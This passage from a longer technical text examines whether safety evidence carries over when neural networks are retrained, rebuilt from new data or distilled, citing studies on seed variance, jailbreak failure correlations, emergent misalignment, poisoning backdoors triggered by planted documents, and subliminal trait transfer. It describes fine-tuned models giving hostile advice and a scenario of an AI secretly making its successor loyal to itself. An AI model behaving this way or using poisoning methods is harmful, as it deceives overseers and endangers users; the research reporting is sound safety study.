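Salako and colleagues extended the method to an unchanged system in a new environment, as with Ariane. In their example, a self-driving car has covered many miles in City A without a fatal accident and is about to start work in City B. Its makers want 95 per cent confidence that it causes no more than one fatal event in 100 million miles, roughly the American average for human drivers. They are already 90 per cent sure that it is a hundred times safer than that. Without evidence from another city, they would need 75.5 million miles in City B without a fatality. If they are also 95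 per cent sure that City B is no more dangerous for the car than City A, then by the paper's formula for this case, 460 million miles without a fatality in City A would reduce the requirement in City B to about 17 million.

Beyond that point, more clean miles in City A lower the guaranteed confidence. With no driving in City B, it peaks at 94 per cent and then falls to 86 per cent after ten billion clean miles in City A. The stated beliefs allow for a car that is almost perfect in City A but only mediocre in City B, and each further clean mile in City A is slightly more likely with that car than with one that is very good in both. No real assessor would lose confidence in a car because it drove well, so the result mainly shows that the stated beliefs were incomplete. It also shows that miles in City A can't remove the doubt about whether City B is harder.

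Assessors need another way to reduce that doubt. One method is to sort the situations into types and show that the new environment presents fewer of the difficult ones. This works only if the system is as reliable as before within each type. An assessor who classed the first Ariane 5 flight as a normal launch would have missed the problem, because the unit's reliability in normal launches had changed.

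## Neural networks trained again on the same data

A neural network trained a second time, with the same recipe and the same data, can have different weights from the first and so fail on different inputs, even if it is used in exactly the same conditions. This is the opposite of the problem with Ariane 5's guidance software, which would have failed on the same inputs on either rocket but was used on different flights from Ariane 4's.

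### Why a second run gives different weights

A different seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training doesn't erase the effect, even though both runs correct errors on the same data. The reason is easiest to see in a network with only two weights.

Suppose a network has to report a temperature from two sensors, which always agreed while engineers were collecting the training data. When both sensors read x, the network's output is w₁x + w₂x, so any two weights that add up to 1 give the right answer. Both weights receive the same input, so each training step changes them by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps the initial value set by the seed. A run that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3, while one that starts at −0.2 and 0.4 ends at 0.2 and 0.8. These two networks give identical outputs as long as the sensors agree, so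 testing the outputs can't distinguish them. But if the second sensor breaks and reads zero, the first network reports 70 per cent of the true temperature and the second reports 20 per cent.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source that were not used in training). They distinguish this from faults built into the data. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink did predict the diagnosis in the training photographs, so a second network trained on them would probably use it too, and testing either network would reveal the fault in both. With underspecification,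 each training run can produce a network with a different fault.

### Two early experiments

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (further trained) BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

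On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two gave the same answer to 93 per cent of the questions on average. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to catch a model that relies on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, though the words are the same. On these subject-object swaps, the copies scored from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent, with an average of 19 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

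Some failures did recur in every copy. None of the 100 scored above 4 per cent on similar pairs with passive sentences, which required judging, for example, whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies that the senators helped the managers. The researchers could have learned of this failure in all the copies by testing one, but they could have learned very little about one copy's performance on swaps by testing another.

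D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image recognition. They trained one type of network from scratch 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger network 30 times, starting from weights already trained on another large image collection. They tested all the networks on ordinary photographs and on badly corrupted ones.

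| Test images | Trained from scratch: average accuracy (standard deviation between runs) | Fine-tuned: average accuracy (standard deviation between runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

Across runs from scratch, scores varied 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary images also did little to predict its score on corrupted ones. The larger network was much more accurate on every corruption, but its accuracy on images with altered contrast varied more between runs than the smaller network's.

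Their medical example was a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times with different random starting weights, then tested all ten models on a type of camera that was absent from the training images. The models' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera's test set was much smaller (287 images against 3,712), which makes scores vary more, but the difference remained statistically significant after allowing for this. Two of the models estimated the probability of disease almost equally reliably for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A clinic that replaced its camera might get good or poor results, depending on which of the ten apparently equivalent models it had installed.

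### What repeats in language models

Most research on repeated training still uses small models, because each run is expensive. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of the Pythia language models, bringing the total to ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent between runs of the same size, and the models went through the same phases of learning at about the same time.

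The two exceptions were both among the ten runs at the largest size. Their training error suddenly jumped, and they finished with unusually low accuracy. Individual answers were also less stable than total scores. Agreement between runs was about halfway between chance and perfect. For example, two models that would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance would actually agree on about 62 per cent.

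These models had no safety training, so the study could not show whether refusals repeat. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that words a harmful request so as to get past a model's refusals. The researchers used models that others had already pretrained, each with a billion weights. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each of 25 sets of training data, there were three models pretrained with different seeds. The researchers gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models.

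The researchers gave each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of models' failure rates across the prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' rates rose and fell together perfectly.

| What the two models shared, besides the safety-training procedure | Average correlation |
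|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data and seed, but separate pretraining runs (one data set only) | 0.844 |
| Data, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

Retraining on the same data reproduced the pattern of failures only slightly better than training on different data. The same attack method worked best on both models in 27 per cent of pairs from different pretraining runs, compared with 67 per cent of pairs from the same run.

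The models still failed on many of the same prompts. The tenth of prompts that worked best against one model were only about 7 per cent less successful against a model from another run on the same data. Retraining is therefore a poor way to get an independent backup, since an attack that works on the first model will often work on the second. Retraining also weakens any protection tailored to the original, because the new model has partly different weaknesses. A filter that blocks the prompts known to break the first model would miss some that break the second.

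The data affected the total failure rate more than it affected the pattern of failures. Chang and colleagues attribute about 49 per cent of the variation in this rate to the data, 32 per cent to the pretraining run and 19 per cent to the order of the safety training, though all three figures are very uncertain. Their labelling software missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 53 per cent, which fell to about 28 per cent after a check against human labels. Mislabelling could have distorted the correlations too, but the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand and still found that models from the same pretraining run matched each other more closely than models from different runs.

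Changing the order of the safety training had little effect, but fine-tuning BERT 100 times gave very different results on swapped sentences. One likely reason for the difference is that the safety training included many examples of refusing, which the jailbreak tests measured, while BERT's training examples did little to correct its reliance on shared words. If so, a developer can expect a behaviour to repeat more reliably when the training teaches it directly.

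### Larger models and noisy tests

The evidence on larger models comes mostly from repeating only the later stages of training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two released models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on general questions and answers unrelated to safety. They repeated each fine-tuning with five seeds, then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more likely to comply in every case, but the size of the effect varied. In the most extreme case, the smaller model complied with 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Some of that gap probably came from the random choice of words in the answers.

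*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer differed by at most 2.3 percentage points between seeds, while the share of harmless requests refused differed by up to 8 points. The largest effects of changing the training data were much bigger. With only two seeds per method, though, the comparison could easily have missed a rare bad run.

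*Emergent misalignment* seems to be an especially hard safety failure to reproduce. It occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights, and only two showed the problem consistently across random seeds. A developer who runs a training recipe once and sees no misalignment therefore can't tell whether the recipe is safe or whether another seed might have produced misalignment.

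Some of the variation between runs is only luck with the test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller size, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of questions. Genuine differences between the trained models therefore accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. For the larger size, the standard deviations were 2.24 points and an estimated 2.08 points, so genuine differences accounted for about 86 per cent of the variance.

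Small safety tests are especially prone to this kind of chance variation. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two models trained by the same procedure differed by 20 percentage points in how often they refused harmful requests. The test had only ten prompts, so this was a difference of two refusals. With so few prompts, an observed refusal rate of 50 per cent is compatible with a true rate between 24 and 76 per cent.

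### Repeating a run bit for bit

Chang and colleagues reused the seed for one of their models, pretraining it twice more from identical starting weights, with the same code and data in the same order. The reruns matched the original only slightly better than models with different seeds did, as the table above shows. The two reruns also used the same hardware and software as each other, but the correlation between them was still only 0.851.

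The remaining difference comes from rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors, which do most neural network training, split long sums into many parts and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so a tiny difference early in training can grow and result in a different network.

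An exact repetition must therefore match

- the data, the order of the examples and the way they are grouped into batches;
- the starting weights and every later random choice;
- the training code and the libraries of mathematical routines it uses;
- the order of additions within each processor and between processors;
- the hardware's rules for rounding and for handling very small numbers.

Retraining a network to get an exact copy is easiest on identical machines. *mlf-core* (2021) reports that training with deterministic settings gave exactly the same result on two machines with the same hardware, but a different result on other hardware. These settings also slowed training. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes small medical models whose weights were identical after separate training runs on the same hardware. For one network, replacing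 a single unpredictable operation added about 1 per cent to the training time, while the usual deterministic setting added 20 to 30 per cent.

Getting the same weights on different hardware slows training much more. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with 1.6 billion weights that their company, Gensyn, trained so that anyone could check the work. Their software makes every processor add numbers in the same order and round in the same way. It also sets extremely small numbers to zero on all machines, because Apple's graphics processors already do so. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the order of the data stays the same even if the number of machines changes. On the six machines Gensyn used, each with eight graphics processors, training was about five times slower than with well-optimised ordinary software.

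Gensyn published the data, the code and intermediate copies of the weights, so an outsider can recompute any of the roughly 81,000 training steps on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. Recomputing the whole run on one machine would take far too long, so the company proposes that many people each check a few steps.

Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from the scores they receive. Repeating this training exactly also requires the model to generate identical answers. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) explains that the software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights can calculate quite different probabilities for the same text, and presents a method that makes them agree bit for bit. According to *Reproducibility is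 the New Copyleft* (2026), developers have achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning by using deterministic answer generation, with an overhead of about 34 per cent.

If retraining reproduces the original's weights bit for bit, the new model is as safe as a direct copy of the file. The match can also show that the developer trained the original on the declared data, with nothing harmful added. But it provides no new evidence about the training recipe, because it doesn't show what other random seeds would produce.

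### How many runs would certify a recipe?

A safety test of one trained model certifies that model, within the limits of the test. It also gives some evidence about the training recipe, but a model from another run is a new design and needs its own tests. The number of runs needed to certify the recipe depends on whether the claim is about an average model or nearly every model.

Averages are the easier case. In the study by Chang and colleagues, a single model's failure rate typically differed from the average for its training data by 3.44 percentage points. With k independent pretraining runs, the error in estimating that average falls to

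3.44 / √k.

Three runs reduce it to 1.99 points, and twelve to about 1 point. The 25 data sets' averages had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so when the researchers compared two data sets using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23 per cent of the time.

Adding more test questions doesn't remove the variation between random seeds. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between medical imaging methods whose scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The difference between two such models has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 points, even if the test set is unlimited. One method must lead by about 2.3 points before the chance that it is really the worse one drops below 5 per cent. With realistic test sets, the lead had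 to be more than 3 points in the simulations.

A safety certificate would usually have to cover nearly every model that the recipe could produce. Suppose a share b of all runs gives an unsafe model. The chance that n runs in a row are all safe is (1 − b)ⁿ, so to have confidence c that the unsafe share is below b, a developer needs

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − b)

safe runs with no unsafe ones. At 95 per cent confidence, this means 29 runs to show that fewer than one in ten is unsafe, and 299 to show that fewer than one in a hundred is. Three runs, which is more than most developers can afford, prove very little. If one run in five goes wrong, as happened with accuracy in the largest PolyPythias models, there is still a 51 per cent chance that three runs will all look fine.

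A developer could use fewer runs if every model scored far inside the safety limit and the scores followed a regular pattern, such as a bell curve. But the two failed PolyPythias runs are a reason to doubt that pattern, because they were much worse than the variation among the other eight would suggest.

Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-weight model took about 15,000 hours of processor time. At that rate, 29 runs would take 435,000 hours, or about 50 years on a single processor, and 299 runs would take 4.5 million hours. Testing every model would take more processor time.

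For a large language model, testing each new model before release is much cheaper than certifying the training recipe. Certifying a recipe makes more sense for small networks that a company expects to retrain hundreds of times, such as an image classifier that it adapts for each hospital. Even then, the certificate would cover only networks trained on the same data as those used for certification. It would not cover a network trained on a hospital's own images, because new data changes the recipe.

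## Neural networks rebuilt without the original training data

A developer who has another network's architecture and training code but not its data has to train on new data. The result is a new design, and almost none of the original's test results apply to it, because an untrained network's answers are noise and whatever the tests measured came from training. The same code could produce a weather forecaster from one set of records and a chess player from another.

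A little of the evidence about the original also applies to a rebuilt network. If the original's training was stable, training a network of the same size on similar data probably will be too. Limits set by the architecture, such as how much text the network can read at once, also stay the same. But these properties have little to do with whether the network will refuse to help with a crime.

### What open-weight developers leave out

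Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, so copying one doesn't require the training data. The data matter to people who want to find out where a behaviour came from or to build their own modified version.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, in January 2025 and published a detailed technical report. According to Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, which announced a project to rebuild the model in public, DeepSeek left out the training data, an explanation of how it chose them, and the training code. It also left out the verifiers, the programs that mark a model's answers during reinforcement learning, according to slides from CH Open (2025), a Swiss open-source association. One contributor to *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, argues that the release doesn't meet the Initiative's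 definition of open-source AI, which requires the code for filtering the data and training the model. Gensyn, by contrast, published the data and code for its much smaller OPEN-1B.

Hugging Face, which hosts models online, planned the rebuild in three steps: train small models on R1's answers, repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning with new data, then run the whole sequence from a base model (one that has only had pretraining). *Open R1* (2025), the project's page, reports only the first step as complete. The team replaced DeepSeek's missing data with 350,000 of R1's worked solutions in mathematics, programming and science. It trained a model with 7 billion weights on them and compared it with one that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, built from the same base model.

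| Test | Hugging Face's model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

These scores are close, but they compare two small imitators of R1, not R1 and a rebuild of it. The four tests also include no harmful requests, so two models could score the same on all of them even if only one refused to explain how to make a poison. Comparing their safety would require separate tests of both models.

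### Changing one per cent of the text

Researchers can find out how much a difference in data matters by training several models with the same architecture and code and changing only part of the text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion weights, varying only what the text contained about AI. They trained each model on about 550 billion *tokens* (words or fragments of words).

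The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own values. The researchers drew some of the questions from articles about AI safety and others from textbooks. They also generated millions of documents in which AIs faced the situations in the article questions and behaved well or badly. They generated none for the textbook questions, to see whether any effect would spread to those too.

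| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on extra stories of bad AIs made the bad choice 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so this is weak evidence that the model had learned to prefer bad behaviour. Scores on the textbook questions did not change. The improvement from stories of good AIs is much more convincing, because it was large and extended to situations that the added documents did not cover.

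Developers normally follow pretraining with *post-training*, which teaches a model to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, then repeated the article questions with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the one given extra stories of good AIs, so the same post-training did not remove the effect of different pretraining data.

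The model trained on extra stories about bad AIs made fewer bad choices after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. If so, a developer who knows exactly how a rebuild's data differ from the original's may still misjudge which model is safer.

Each version was trained only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed. A further experiment makes luck an unlikely explanation for the main result. The researchers took the finished model trained on ordinary text and trained it on another 500 million tokens about good AIs, less than 0.1 per cent of its total training data. After post-training, it made the bad choice 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on such stories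 throughout. The extended model started from the ordinary model's weights, so a lucky pretraining seed can't explain its improvement.

The study has other limits. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that many developers now use, and they chose between two written options rather than acting. Even so, someone who rebuilt a model from a fresh collection of web pages would probably match the languages and subjects but might overlook the number of stories about treacherous robots, much as NNSA overlooked the impurity in Fogbank.

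### Six thousand coding examples

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, but it can change a model just as much. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as it had been trained to do. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original gave none. It told one user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. The study was the first to demonstrate this effect, which is called emergent misalignment.

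*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports two controls, fine-tuning on secure code and fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational, and neither had this effect. The educational control is more informative because its answers were also insecure and only their apparent purpose had changed. A rebuilder who matched the answers in a data set but reworded the questions could therefore get a model with very different behaviour.

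Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, a Colombian news report, puts the rate of harmful answers at 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. Fine-tuning on other narrow subjects can also produce the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports with 168 questions from outside those subjects, and between 27 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

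The 20 per cent figure probably overstates how often a typical question would get a bad answer. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that it comes from eight questions, which the original researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions those researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points. The two open models that became misaligned with every seed both had more than 200 billion weights.

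Some of what looks like misalignment may be damage to the model's general ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models and found that all of them gave fewer coherent answers afterwards. The models had already scored between 46 and 70 per cent on deception before fine-tuning, which left less room for an increase. The study used one seed per model, although Schreiber and Goldstein had found that three of their models became misaligned with one seed but not with another.

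Schreiber and Goldstein also recommend stopping fine-tuning early. They saved each model several times during fine-tuning and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than the same model fine-tuned on secure code. On average, this version had already learned 93 per cent of the task. The advice is useful, but the lack of a significant difference is a weak standard for safety, as it was for the FAA's engine parts. Stopping early also helps only developers who know that their data might be harmful and test for it as they train.

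### Two hundred and fifty planted documents

Someone may also plant harmful text in the training data, since much of a language model's data comes from public web pages, which anyone can write. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many planted documents it takes to give a model a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase is in the prompt. In their main experiments, the backdoor made the model write gibberish. In smaller experiments, it made the model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests.

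For the main experiments, the researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, using three seeds for each combination of settings. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. When the researchers fine-tuned finished models, the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the data, even with 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000.

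Reading a sample of the data would be very unlikely to reveal so few documents. The planted ones averaged 1,680 tokens. If the rest were about the same length, the 260 billion tokens would amount to some 155 million documents, and the chance that an inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would come across a planted one is

10,000 × 250 / 155,000,000 = 1.6 per cent.

The inspector would have to read nearly two million to have a 95 per cent chance. Two data sets can therefore match on every statistic a developer would think to compare and still produce models that differ in a dangerous way.

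Testing the finished model is no easier, since it behaves normally until a prompt contains the phrase. In the failure-set model, prompts with the phrase are in F, but their share of the test questions, Q, is practically zero. After release, an attacker who knows the phrase can make Q as large as they like. A rebuild from different data would probably lose the original's backdoors, but it might gain others.

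Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the post-training that commercial models go through, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They studied only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more documents. The result is good evidence that a tiny difference in data can change a model, but it does not show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial one.

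### Learning from the original's answers

Someone without the original data can use the original model to generate new data, as Hugging Face did with R1. In distillation, developers call the original model the *teacher* and the new one the *student*. An outsider usually sees only the teacher's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) notes that companies with proprietary models hide the training data, the architecture and the probability the model gives each possible next word.

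In 2023 several groups trained open models, including Alpaca and Vicuna, on the answers of commercial models and reported similar performance. Gudibande and colleagues found that these models copied the originals' style better than their ability. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, adds that they still lagged in factual accuracy and problem solving. This is no longer true for some narrow skills. Hugging Face reports that a model with 32 billion weights, trained on R1's solutions to programming problems, can outperform R1 itself on problems from an international olympiad.

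The finding is still a useful warning about safety, because a student can sound like a careful teacher without having learned when to be careful. A student that agrees with its teacher almost all the time can also be much less safe. Suppose the teacher fails on a share p of prompts and the student behaves differently on a share d. The student's failure rate could then be anything up to

p + d.

If the teacher answers 0.1 per cent of harmful requests and the student behaves the same way on 99 per cent of them, the student could answer up to 1.1 per cent, 11 times the teacher's rate. This limit applies only to prompts like those used to measure how often the two behave differently.

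### Traits that pass through numbers

A student may also learn things that nobody can see in the teacher's answers. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing more than numbers and separators, fine-tune a student on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student names cats far more often than before, although it never saw the instruction and none of its fine-tuning data mention an animal.

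In the original experiments this generally worked only if the teacher and student shared a base model. The reason is easiest to see when the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student. Let d be the difference between their weights, and let J describe how much each output changes when each weight does. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step towards those outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. To check whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the change by d:

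dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|².

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever their outputs differ. The result holds for any prompts, including lists of numbers.

Suppose the two-sensor network starts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and someone makes a teacher by raising the first weight to 0.9. When the sensors agree, the teacher's output is 1.2 times the reading. A student that starts from the original weights and trains only on such cases learns to match this output by raising both weights by 0.1, to 0.8 and 0.4. If the second sensor then breaks and reads zero, the student's output is 80 per cent of the true temperature, compared with 70 per cent for the original and 90 per cent for the teacher. The student has picked up half of the teacher's change in a situation that was not in its training data.

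In a network this simple, each weight belongs to a particular sensor, so a student with different starting weights would change in the same way. The calculation doesn't apply to language models, because their weights acquire their roles during training. A change that makes one model favor cats may do something unrelated in another.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a shared base model is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass on a liking for cats, dogs and tigers from OLMo models to Qwen models and vice versa, and found no transfer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that loved cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in only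 a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found in base models that the teacher and student did not need to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. On balance, a shared base model seems to make the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary.

Nief and colleagues make a different criticism, which concerns the method of fine-tuning. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a block of weights W, the result is

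W + (α/r)BA,

where α sets the strength of the correction, and A and B are narrow blocks whose width r is the *rank*. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, but a correction of rank 8 has only 65,536. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained every weight. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the test began with the same standing instruction as the training, but in only 13 per cent when the researchers left the instruction out. The untrained model's figure was 9 per cent.

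Subliminal learning is fragile, but this is only partly reassuring. Many developers use LoRA because it is cheap, and testers can easily miss a trait that appears only with certain instructions. The student may also acquire a slightly different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often moved towards colours related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's exact trait can miss the change.

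Abilities can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training a student with the same base model on those answers made it 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters than the base model. In a revised version of the experiment, the gain was 32.5 points. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, did not improve. The paper also reports that backdoors can pass from teacher to student.

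A company that distils its own models therefore can't assume that a student trained on harmless-looking answers will be harmless, especially if the student and teacher have the same base model. A rival's student built on a different base model is less likely to inherit the teacher's hidden traits, good or bad.

### Whether students keep the teacher's refusals

A student could in principle learn to refuse from the teacher's examples or keep refusals it had already learned, but developers often don't check whether it does either. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) observes that evaluations of distillation test whether the student keeps the teacher's abilities and leave out properties such as its safety training.

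*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes the most direct attempt to pass on refusals. Researchers sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, fine-tuned three open models on its refusals, and tested them on 3,150 prompts from a different collection. The fine-tuning made the models less safe. All three had already been through their developers' post-training, so good refusals from a stronger model were not enough even to preserve the safety they had.

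Distillation can also weaken a student's refusals even when nothing in the data is harmful. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled ordinary tasks into models from several families. The students became better at the tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The template, the fixed wording placed around each request during training, made the damage worse. The paper used only LoRA and relied on other models to judge the answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

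Hugging Face's 350,000 solutions are the same kind of data, since they cover mathematics, programming and science. A student model trained on them sees few refusals, if any, and may stop refusing some requests it used to refuse. The high scores on reasoning tests would not reveal this.

Distillation can pass on safe behaviour if developers design it for that purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher altered so heavily that it refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions. The paper reports that the students learned the teacher's safety behaviour without also learning to refuse harmless requests. But the method requires control over the teacher's internal workings, so someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it.

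### Models distilled without permission

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax conducted about 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic also says that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards", and that dangerous abilities could therefore spread without the protections that American companies build in.

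Nearly all the evidence in the announcement concerns who sent the prompts and what they wanted. Anthropic describes shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, internet addresses, and account details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It reports no safety test of any model the three companies built. Its wording is also less certain a few lines later, where it says such models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards.

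Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest, since the three companies compete with it. It also supports American limits on chip exports to China, and it uses the announcement to argue that its rivals' progress isn't a sign that those limits have failed. These interests are a reason to want independent evidence, but they don't make the claim false.

The claim is plausible for Claude's own safeguards. Anthropic says the companies wanted examples of reasoning, programming and software tool use, which would include few refusals. The experiments on harmless tasks suggest that training on such examples can even weaken a student model's existing refusals. The student model would also lack any filters and monitors that Anthropic runs around Claude.

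The finished models may still have safeguards, because the three companies can do their own safety training before or after the distillation. How well those safeguards work depends on how well the companies do that training. Anthropic's announcement also says that leading developers routinely and legitimately distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The risk of losing refusals is no smaller in this case, but the developers can freely add safety examples and compare the new model's test results with the teacher's.

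To test Anthropic's claim, researchers would have to give the same harmful requests to Claude, to the distilled model, and to a version of that model trained without Claude's answers. Comparing only the first two would show which refuses more often, but not whether distillation caused the difference. If the version trained without Claude's answers complied as readily as the distilled model, distillation would have removed no safeguards, though it might still have made a permissive model more capable.

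## The same weights in a different deployment

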